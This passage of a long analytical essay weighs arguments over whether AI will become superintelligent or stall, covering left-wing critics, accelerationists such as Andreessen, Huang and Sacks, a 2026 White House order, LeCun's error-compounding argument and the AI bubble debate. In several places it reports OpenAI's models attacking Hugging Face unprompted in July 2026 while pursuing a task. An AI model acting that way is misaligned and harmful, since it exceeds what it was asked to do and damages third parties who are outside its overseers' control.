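Merchant answered within weeks in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, successful local campaigns against data centres, and state laws. He also cited the public support that actors and screenwriters won in 2023 when they went on strike against, among other things, the use of AI to undermine their jobs. He wondered whether people accuse the left of ignorance to change the terms of the debate.

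This is a strong reply to the claim that the left has no influence. But it does little to answer the claim that left-wing intellectuals underestimate AI, since a union can win a good contract even if left-wing magazines are wrong about language models.

In an angrier reply for Aftermath, *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson says leftists love high-speed trains and mRNA vaccines and judge AI by whether it improves their lives and livelihoods. As a writer in a shrinking industry, Jackson finds that it doesn't. Doctorow makes a related distinction in his 2026 book. *Errors, Not Hallucinations* (Pennisi, 2026) quotes his advice to switch "from fighting technologies to fighting bosses".

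On capability, however, Jackson does what Kagan-Kans accuses the left of doing. Jackson insists that predicting words remains as simple as it sounds even after billions of repetitions, and cites as proof that AI often miscounts the letter R in "strawberry". This failure, famous among chatbots in 2024, shows that a system can be bad at spelling, but it is little evidence of whether the same system can write a program that counts the letters correctly.

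Catherine Bracy mostly agreed with Kagan-Kans. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California that campaigns for rules on AI. In *The Critics are Right*, she writes that anyone who works on AI policy on the left has to admit that many of their colleagues think the technology is overrated. She knows these people and has no reason to embarrass them, so her account is stronger evidence than the four magazine quotations.

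Bracy also makes a humanist argument against disbelief. She thinks the left talks about algorithmic bias and corporate governance while the public wonders what it means to be human when machines can imitate us. She argues that the left can't tell a moving story about that if it has already conceded that the machines don't matter. A historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's essay described this kind of humanism in universities. The historian wrote that humanities scholars worry less about whether AI works than about students getting it too early, like a calculator before they can add. People who worry about that are assuming AI works. The historian did often hear that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, and attributed this to "cope".

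Bracy says it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is near, because AI is already changing society. That is true of her campaigns on surveillance and working conditions, but less true of planning for mass unemployment or negotiating a treaty to slow a race to superintelligence, because a government that starts late may not have time. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* recounts a similar exchange with the writer Freddie deBoer, who argued that people won't need to be shouted at to notice a truly big change. The columnist agreed but answered that the change might come suddenly rather than gradually, so it would be wise to do some thinking in advance.

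### Sanders, Bores and a divided left

Bernie Sanders, the most famous socialist in American politics, accepts the premise about corporate power but still expects AI to be enormously powerful. Hayward (2026), in the New Statesman, calls him rare among progressives for grappling with how AI will change society. In a video Hayward describes, Sanders interviews Claude, which tells him that the technology is fundamentally about profit. By September 2026 Sanders was warning of grave risks to humanity, according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). That month he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

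Some of his natural allies were dismayed. Nathalie Maréchal, a guest on Bender's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in May 2026, spoke of his "descent into doomerism" and regretted that a man with such a long record on labour was buying into nonsense. Bender called it "absolutely dreadful".

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, is a less famous counterexample. In February 2026 he was running for Congress, and AI regulation was a large part of his platform. He told Kagan-Kans that voters who approached him were worried about what AI could do and didn't dismiss it. Kagan-Kans concludes that left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals do, which Bores attributes to the politicians' daily contact with the public.

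By autumn, intellectuals on the left were divided too. In Jacobin, Leigh Phillips argued that the left should stop dismissing AI's dangers as hype and confront them through unions and regulation. The broadcaster Chris Hedges opened an October interview with the historian Jill Lepore by describing the attack on Hugging Face and the prospect of self-improving AI, both of which he treated as serious. Yet the introduction to *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* describes the capitalists behind AI as the greatest risk, ahead of the technology itself.

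Kagan-Kans's contrast with the right was also becoming outdated. In February he had found that nearly all conservatives agreed AI was not a fake technology, and he thought they were more alert than the left to its dangers. In September an editor at a conservative magazine wrote in *The Left Is Right About AI*, published in The American Conservative, that a consensus was growing on the right that "AI doomerism" was foolish or worse. He admitted, with some pain, that he agreed with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein. However, the conservatives he disagreed with may be denying AI's dangers rather than its capabilities.

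Merchant (2026) still says in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* that AI won't exterminate the human race. But after Coxon's resignation, people who rarely talked about AI began asking him how worried they should be, and he thought the idea of extinction might help fuel the movement against the big technology companies. If he is right, talk of extinction could draw attention to corporate power instead of away from it.

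## Why do some accelerationists expect powerful tools but no superintelligence?

Some accelerationists doubt that AI will become superintelligent as firmly as Bender does, even though they want to speed up its development and many of its critics on the left want to slow it down.

Other accelerationists expect superintelligence and welcome it, so they don't deny that AI will become very powerful. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the best-known branch of the movement, spread on Twitter from 2022, largely through the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos. He argued that physics favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, that intelligence is very good at this, and that people should therefore help intelligence grow and spread. He and his co-author added that they had no special loyalty to biological life.

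Some accelerationists think AI will remain a tool that serves whoever uses it. They expect it to make a programmer or a doctor far more productive, but not to run the software company or the hospital.

### Andreessen's toaster

You can't always tell from a person's label which group they belong to. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile and named Beff Jezos as a patron saint of techno-optimism. But *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control.

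He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals have goals because billions of years of evolution prepared them to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code. He says AI doesn't want anything because it isn't alive, and that it is no more likely to come to life than a toaster.

Andreessen is denying that AI is dangerous here, but he sets no limit on what it can do. In the same essay, he promises every child an "infinitely knowledgeable" tutor and says AI will help people do much better at everything they now use their own intelligence for. He hopes it will help cure all diseases and reach the stars. He also imagines machines replacing all existing human labour, and says we should be so lucky.

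Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals is a claim about capability only if having a goal means being able to steer towards a result. A chess program steers towards checkmate without wanting anything. An AI system that ran a company for a year would also have to keep working towards some result and get around obstacles. If Andreessen means that AI has no desires, he may be right, but a system without desires can still do damage by pursuing a badly chosen result. If he means that AI can't pursue results, he is denying an ability that current systems already have to some degree.

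The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, complains that Andreessen changes his description of AI to suit his argument. Andreessen calls AI infinitely compassionate when he lists its benefits, but only code when he discusses its dangers. Like Andreessen, Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so his complaint doesn't come from fear of that outcome.

The essay also implies some doubt about how capable AI will become. It describes a future in which every scientist, engineer and head of government has an AI assistant, which assumes that the scientist still has something to contribute. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone. Programs are now so good that a human partner adds little. If AI tutors and assistants really become infinitely knowledgeable, the same could happen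 in science, and Andreessen doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

### Huang's distant "God AI"

Jensen Huang expresses this doubt more openly. He runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Both he and Andreessen make money from AI, though that alone doesn't make them right or wrong. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says about AI. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Someone who thinks people will find other work can reject that warning and still expect AI to become very capable.

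In January 2026, on the podcast No Priors, Huang went beyond his claims about jobs and doubted that superintelligence was near. He said no researcher had any reasonable ability to create a "God AI", meaning a system that understands human language, genomes, proteins and physics all supremely well. He thought one might come someday, but on a biblical timescale.

Two months later he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Fridman had defined it as AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang pointed out that the company wouldn't have to last. He also said there was no chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. His statements are consistent, because an AI that makes one hit app is very far from a God AI. Quoting only his sentence about AGI would make him sound as if he expected superintelligence soon.

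Huang's best argument for a long wait is that nobody knows how to build such a system. That argument is weaker if AI helps with the research. An accelerationist who expects only tools therefore needs a reason to think recursive self-improvement won't work, or won't work soon.

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

David Sacks offered such a reason on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Sacks, a technology investor, was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In a post on X that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces, he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Sacks, people who warned of catastrophe had predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He made three observations against this:

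- The leading models had similar scores on benchmarks.
- Companies kept overtaking one another with new models, which he said shouldn't be possible once one of them achieves a rapid take-off.
- Models were specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.

Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* takes the main point to be that one model is unlikely to dominate all the others. The three observations do support that, but the prediction Sacks describes is both that AI will improve AI and that a single company will get far ahead as a result. AI could improve AI without putting any one company far ahead.

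Similar scores are evidence that no company had pulled far ahead of the others by August 2025. But they are little evidence for or against self-improvement, because several companies could all be using AI to speed up their research at about the same rate. Their models would then keep getting similar scores while all improving faster and faster.

Close competition might not last if progress sped up. Suppose one company is two months ahead of another, and the length of task their models can handle doubles every four months. The leader's model can then handle tasks about 41 percent longer. If the length doubled every month instead, the same lead would let it handle tasks four times as long. Competing models may therefore have had similar scores in 2025 because a short lead made little difference at that year's pace of progress.

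Overtaking is slightly better evidence. Sacks is right that it would be hard to overtake a company whose AI was already improving itself rapidly, but overtaking shows only that no such take-off had happened yet. Even *AI 2027* didn't expect one until 2027, and its fictional leading company was then only months ahead of its rivals. His observations count for more against earlier writers who imagined one system suddenly leaping ahead of the whole world. Public releases can also hide a lead, since a company may have a stronger unreleased model, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026.

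The argument from specialisation is the weakest of the three. It is a reason to doubt that one model will be best at everything, but a company doing AI research would want a model that specialises in coding and mathematics.

Sacks has a better argument further down the post. He says models are "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people must give them context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat. He borrows a phrase from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who says AI works "middle-to-middle" rather than end to end. If that stays true, AI can't do research by itself, so this argument does count against recursive self-improvement. Sacks also goes beyond denying the danger here and calls AGI itself overhyped.

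Sacks's "zero" now looks wrong, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. People had still set the task the models were trying to complete, as Sacks could point out, but someone who had to check every output would have noticed the attack before it succeeded.

Sacks also acknowledged that the situation could change, because the race was highly dynamic, and he praised the improvements in quality and price. On Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen endorsed Sacks's post. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it made both the destructive and the utopian extremes less likely. Both men were making revisable judgements about the evidence in August 2025, though Sacks's "were wrong" was too confident for a prediction whose date hadn't arrived.

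### Has AI begun to speed up its own improvement?

Better evidence came a year later, in September 2026, when Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures need outside checking, but such a large increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only ever handles the middle of a task.

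Anthropic also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress and didn't find one. This may seem to contradict the index, but simple arithmetic shows that it doesn't. Suppose AI does a share $s$ of the research so fast that it takes no time, and the rest takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

With $s$ at 26 percent, the factor is only 1.35. AI would have to take over half of the work before the pace could double, and at 90 percent the pace could rise tenfold. The formula simplifies real research, since AI also helps with work that people lead, and some of the work Claude leads still takes time. Experiments may also have to wait for computer chips, even if AI designs the experiments quickly. But the formula shows why a large change in who does the work may at first have little effect on speed.

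Cunningham and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in a paper that describes the feedback loops in AI research as not yet strong enough. A feedback loop can exist and still be too weak to keep progress accelerating. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model, and the model then makes its researchers 20 percent faster. If the next model requires 30 percent more work, it will take 13 months, so progress slows even though AI is helping. If it requires only 10 percent more work, it will take 11 months. If this repeats with each new model, the following one will take about 10 months, and progress will keep accelerating.

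Sacks was therefore right that no rapid take-off had happened in 2025, and by September 2026 it still hadn't. But the evidence does not support the assumption that AI will always need human help. An accelerationist who predicts only tools has to argue that the difficulty of the work will keep rising faster than AI can speed it up, or that people will remain necessary for a large part of it, and Sacks's three observations don't show either.

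### Sacks after the post

In early 2026, Sacks attacked pessimism rather than predictions of superintelligence. At the World Economic Forum in January, he warned that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Someone could give this warning whether they expected superintelligence next year or never.

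By August, Sacks was emphasising AI's power. He wrote that Amodei thought the most advanced AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, quotes this as part of an argument against a regulatory agency. The statement is consistent with Sacks's earlier views. He had always thought AI was powerful enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a year earlier he had already feared an "Orwellian" alliance of government and one dominant company. The statement is also compatible with his doubt that AI would become an independent power.

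Sacks's next statement, in September, is harder to interpret. When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slower pace, he told the technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) says he backed their warnings and the idea of a slowdown. But he could also have been daring them to slow down because he doubted that they meant it. By then, Sacks had left his job as AI adviser to become co-chair of the president's council on science and technology.

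### The White House adopts a word

The administration's language changed far more than Sacks's did. Veja's *O que é a força-tarefa criada por Trump para política federal* reports that Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax on 19 September 2026. Three days later he told the United Nations that America should call the technology "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. In the same speech, he mocked claims that AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

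On 29 September Donald Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Its stated reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly "amplify human ingenuity", which describes them as tools. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the text, suggests a simpler reason, that AI had become unpopular. In one poll, 71 percent wanted stricter rules and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

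Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of "Super Intelligence", which covers anything that an existing law defines as artificial intelligence. That law includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. An email spam filter would probably qualify. The order also calls for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days, so the meaning could change.

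On the same day, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Veja describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement that provides for internal checks, outside audits and board reviews. Trump called the standards "morally binding". He then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge.

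The Force is better evidence of what officials believe, because it requires them to do some work. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report on risks to finance, energy, food and water, among other things. Its reported charter also proposes studying whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government when someone hacks them or tries to get around their safeguards. Sacks takes part as an outsider. Scott Kupor, a vice chair and former executive at Andreessen's investment firm, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims. But according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he opposes slowing down because he thinks America's adversaries would carry on. Clayton opposes a pause for much the same reason.

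So officials seem to have adopted the word without the belief it normally expresses. They accept that current AI is capable enough to threaten a power grid, and Trump says AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution. But none of this amounts to predicting machines that far exceed the best humans at nearly everything. A government that expected such machines would probably ask what happens when AI does its own research, but that isn't on the reported list of subjects.

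The new usage has already made it harder to tell what people believe. *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn't Exist* (Welborn, 2026) excerpts an article in which Jordan Schachtel calls the technology "SI" throughout. Schachtel accepts that it is an extremely powerful breakthrough that engineers may sometimes need to restrict, but dismisses the fear of an uncontrollable system as unproven theory. Under the order's definition, "superintelligence" could refer even to a spam filter, so saying that it has arrived need not be the astonishing claim it was in 2025.

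### "Superintelligence is arriving"

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", using the word in its older sense. He was reacting to news that an Anthropic mathematician, working with Claude, believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Some news outlets reported the proof as fact, but Common Dreams called it unverified, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* said the hypothesis remained unsolved.

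Raj (2026) sets out Wang's reasoning in *Superintelligence is arriving*. In December 2024 an OpenAI model began solving the hardest problems in an American mathematics competition for school students. Wang thinks those problems take more intellectual ability than most engineers or business people need day to day. AI still lacked context and practical know-how, but over the next two years it gained enough of both to become useful at coding and cybersecurity. Wang now expects the same to happen in every field, because the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He also thinks AI should soon be able to do AI research, because it is easier than the Riemann hypothesis.

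Sacks had named nearly the same gaps in 2025, when he said that models needed context and checking, and that start-ups would solve "last mile" problems. He expected those gaps to give people and specialised companies lasting work, while Wang expects AI to close them. They disagree mainly about how fast a system gains practical knowledge once it is clever enough.

Wang's own history suggests that it doesn't follow immediately. If AI was clever enough for most office work in December 2024, it still couldn't do most office jobs alone after two more years of effort. Some experiments also take time however clever the experimenter is. Finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. But AI research relies on experiments that run on computers, so Wang's argument is stronger there than in medicine. If the Riemann proof turns out to be wrong, he will lose his most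 striking example, but he could still cite the progress in coding and cybersecurity.

Wang's statement doesn't show that people who expected only tools had changed their minds. He runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg told staff when he created the division in June 2025 that superintelligence was "coming into sight", according to Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence*. On the same day in November as Wang's statement, Elon Musk went further and welcomed readers to the singularity, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*, but he had been predicting something like it for years.

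Wang did take one idea from the people who want AI to remain a tool. He rejected the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and asked for technology that gives all humans more power to act. The next day, he posted that Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). That appeal makes sense only if recursive self-improvement is a real possibility. Sacks had predicted that AI would stay a tool, whereas Wang thinks companies will have to decide to keep it one. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it.

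## Is it reasonable to expect progress to stall or matter little?

Wang thinks companies will have to decide to keep AI a tool, but they wouldn't need to if it stopped improving anyway. Many people expect technology or economics to hold AI back, whatever they think about human uniqueness or corporate power. They often run together three forecasts:

- The methods behind today's AI will stop producing better systems.
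- The investment boom will collapse.
- Capable AI will spread slowly, so it will take decades to change much.

The predictions that AI will stop improving, that its investors will lose money and that people will be slow to adopt it can each come true without the others. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a story about aircraft. Airliners had been getting faster and larger for years when Boeing began developing the 747 in about 1965, and some people expected commercial space travel next. Passenger jets today are no faster than the 747, yet flying has become cheap and common. The dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many investors, but internet connections kept improving and more people went online. The economic historian Paul David described how factories didn't get half their power from electric motors until about 40 years after the first power stations opened, although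 the technology was improving all the time.

The predicted outcomes can still affect one another. Training new models is expensive, for example, so a financial collapse could slow technical progress. But an argument for one forecast isn't automatically an argument for the other two.

### Do errors pile up until a long answer fails?

The best-known technical argument for a limit comes from Yann LeCun. An LLM writes one token at a time and bases each token on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide on which he turned this into a formula. If $e$ is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

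$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

The formula also applies to larger steps, such as the actions of an AI system doing a long job. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, all 1,000 steps of a job succeed only about 37 percent of the time. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can make $e$ smaller but says this can't eliminate the problem as long as models generate one token after another.

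The mathematics is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent, so the chance of an error at one step is the same whether or not errors occur at other steps. Errors may instead cluster in hard tasks. Suppose a system averages one error per 1,000-step task, but all the errors fall in a tenth of the tasks, with ten errors in each. It then completes 90 percent of its tasks perfectly, rather than the 37 percent expected if errors were independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

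The other assumption is that errors are never repaired. If the system catches and repairs 99 percent of its errors, only one step in 100,000 leaves a lasting error, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 99 percent of the time.

| Steps | Success with no repair | Success if 99% of errors are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 37% |

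Repairing errors at a fixed rate doesn't remove LeCun's limit, but it lets the system work a hundred times longer before reaching it. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) proposes measuring whether real systems follow the formula or can recover from errors. If they can recover, a model mainly needs a way to check its work, and there may be no need to abandon LLMs.

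The blogger artanis once used the same arithmetic to argue that AI was a bubble, since a step that works 99 percent of the time almost never works 1,000 times in a row. In *I need to eat (some of) my words*, artanis admits being wrong about AI systems that write software. These systems can check their work with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. No similar tool can check a legal strategy or a plan for a new hospital. LeCun's argument is therefore more convincing for work that is hard to check, which is the work that Ines, the bridge engineer, doubts AI can do.

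LeCun's wider objection is that LLMs don't understand the physical world. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that LLMs were very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. He proposes a design called JEPA, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of only learning which word comes next. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to develop such "world models" at his own company.

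LeCun therefore expects one particular method to fail, and is trying to build humanlike intelligence with a different one. In a debate that The Decoder describes, he granted that LLMs have superhuman knowledge in the form of text. His opponent, the physicist Adam Brown, pointed to their success on new olympiad problems. Both could be right, since an LLM might do most of the work of a software company without ever learning to clear a table as a toddler does.

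### The slowdown that GPT-5 seemed to show

Many people thought AI progress was ending when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. More than 4,000 users petitioned the company to bring back an older model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted him in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* and asked whether AI was about as good as it would get for a while.

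Newport had reason to ask. OpenAI had been building a larger model, code-named Orion, and Altman had told employees that it would be significantly better than GPT-4. But Newport's New Yorker article, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, reports that Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Companies then put more effort into the later stages of training. Newport compared the first stage to building a car and the later ones to tuning it. He thought tuning would produce better products but no more large leaps.

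Karpf went further in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* and saw the top of an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. The magazine n+1 made the most definite prediction in its essay "Large Language Muddle", published by 18 September 2025. Transformer quotes the essay as predicting that the AI bubble "will burst" and the technology's pace of improvement "will stall".

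Several measures show what happened next. Epoch AI combines many test results into one capability index. FrontierMath's Tier 4 contains its hardest mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. METR's task lengths here are the lengths at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time. The FrontierMath scores come from the Chinese technology site QbitAI, and the other figures come from the organisations that run the tests.

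| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's task length | 3.6 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |

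Progress didn't stall after GPT-5, but it didn't clearly speed up either, at least on Epoch's index. After GPT-5, the index rose at about 16 points a year, while Epoch puts the rate since September 2024 at 14. GPT-5 probably disappointed people in August 2025 partly because they compared it with OpenAI's most recent models rather than with GPT-4. It scored 24 points more than GPT-4, a bigger rise than from GPT-5 to Astra, but OpenAI had released other models in between, so users saw only a small improvement when GPT-5 came out.

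Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped to 99.9 percent when it ran in software with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. METR lowered some recent task lengths by up to a fifth in March. It also says its tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours, so its published figures wouldn't show whether progress on long tasks slowed or accelerated after that spring.

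Tests can also miss what matters to users, but programmers who use AI noticed a change too. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). The change he described came just after the autumn in which n+1 expected a stall.

Newport was right that building ever larger models was producing smaller gains, but he wrongly assumed that the later stages of training could add little. People had already said in 2024 that scaling was dead, and Willison (2024) describes how developers were then turning to models that use more computation on each answer. New methods have so far replaced those with diminishing returns, but they may not always do so. Karpf is right that growth has to level off eventually, but his S-curve can't be used to predict when.

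### Newport's case in 2026

By September 2026 Newport was making a different argument. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Newport answered in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it's possible. If it is possible, he wrote, it is many key innovations away, and bigger LLMs won't be nearly enough.

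Newport may well be right that new ideas are needed. Just over half the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, though many of them still expected it within five years. But Newport doesn't explain why the innovations should take a long time. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as an idea that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, but an old idea can still be correct.

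One reader objected in the comments on the post that the best models had gone from under 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to solving it within the year. Another replied that benchmarks are self-contained tests of knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 requires little knowledge, but the second reader had a point, because a game with a definite solution is very different from a messy job.

Newport thinks AI can be both harmful and useful. He blames reckless experiments by people obsessed with superintelligence for the attack on Hugging Face, and expects more "cyber mayhem" if the experiments continue. He also points out that self-driving cars and programs that study proteins have little to do with LLMs, so AI could advance even if LLMs didn't.

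### Could the boom collapse anyway?

The argument that AI is a financial bubble doesn't depend on this doubt. *What we're talking about when we talk about the AI bubble* (2026) presents it as a problem of timing: whatever AI eventually does for the economy, AI companies can't become profitable before their bills come due and their chips become obsolete.

Horan (2026) calculates in *Understanding the LLM Bubble* that the seven companies most closely tied to generative AI gained $16 trillion in value in three years and now make up a third of the American stock market. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings that year, up 77 percent.

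Revenue is much smaller but has grown faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was above $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September 2026. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these reports are right, the two companies together were taking in about $135 billion a year.

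If everything the four giants buy in 2026 lasts five years, it will cost them $145 billion a year, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn. That excludes electricity, staff and the next year's purchases. But the comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the giants also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing, which bring in far more money. These figures are consistent with either a bubble or a business whose revenue will grow to cover its costs.

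In *The AI bubble is all over now, baby*, Marcus predicted that everything would probably fall apart in 2026. By the end of September it hadn't, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Valuations are also high in a bubble that hasn't burst yet, so this is evidence only against his timing. LeCun said the AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*).

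A crash wouldn't make existing models disappear. Marcus says LLMs will survive it. Karpf recounts that Altman told journalists at a dinner in August 2025 that OpenAI was profitable apart from the cost of training new models, though the colleague he looked to for confirmation squirmed. If Altman was right, a company that could no longer afford to train new models could still sell the ones it had. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that AI could also be transformative and still ruin its investors, if competition passed most of the benefits to customers.

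The boom could do lasting damage even if superintelligence never arrives. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, worries that governments will have neglected clean energy and education by the time the promise of superintelligence fails. He has seen similar promises in fusion energy, where funding quick wins leaves too little for the difficult research. He also describes LLMs as "bad at math", a poor description five months after AI reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, but his concern about wasted money doesn't depend on it.

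### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful case that capable AI will change the world slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. This comparison still implies considerable importance. On average, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's importance almost equal to electricity's.

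They argue that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to a changed society, and that a better model speeds up only part of it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan divides this chain into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the LLM. A company turns it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Early users find uses for the product, such as making simple apps. Finally, people and institutions reorganise around it, which may require new laws or the agreement of many organisations. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

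So Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis doesn't depend much on whether models keep improving. When GPT-5's reception won them new supporters, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that these supporters may have misunderstood the thesis. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against their thesis.

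They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent used one on a given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

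More recent evidence partly supports them. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because if every firm becomes more efficient, competition may turn the gains into lower prices rather than higher profits.

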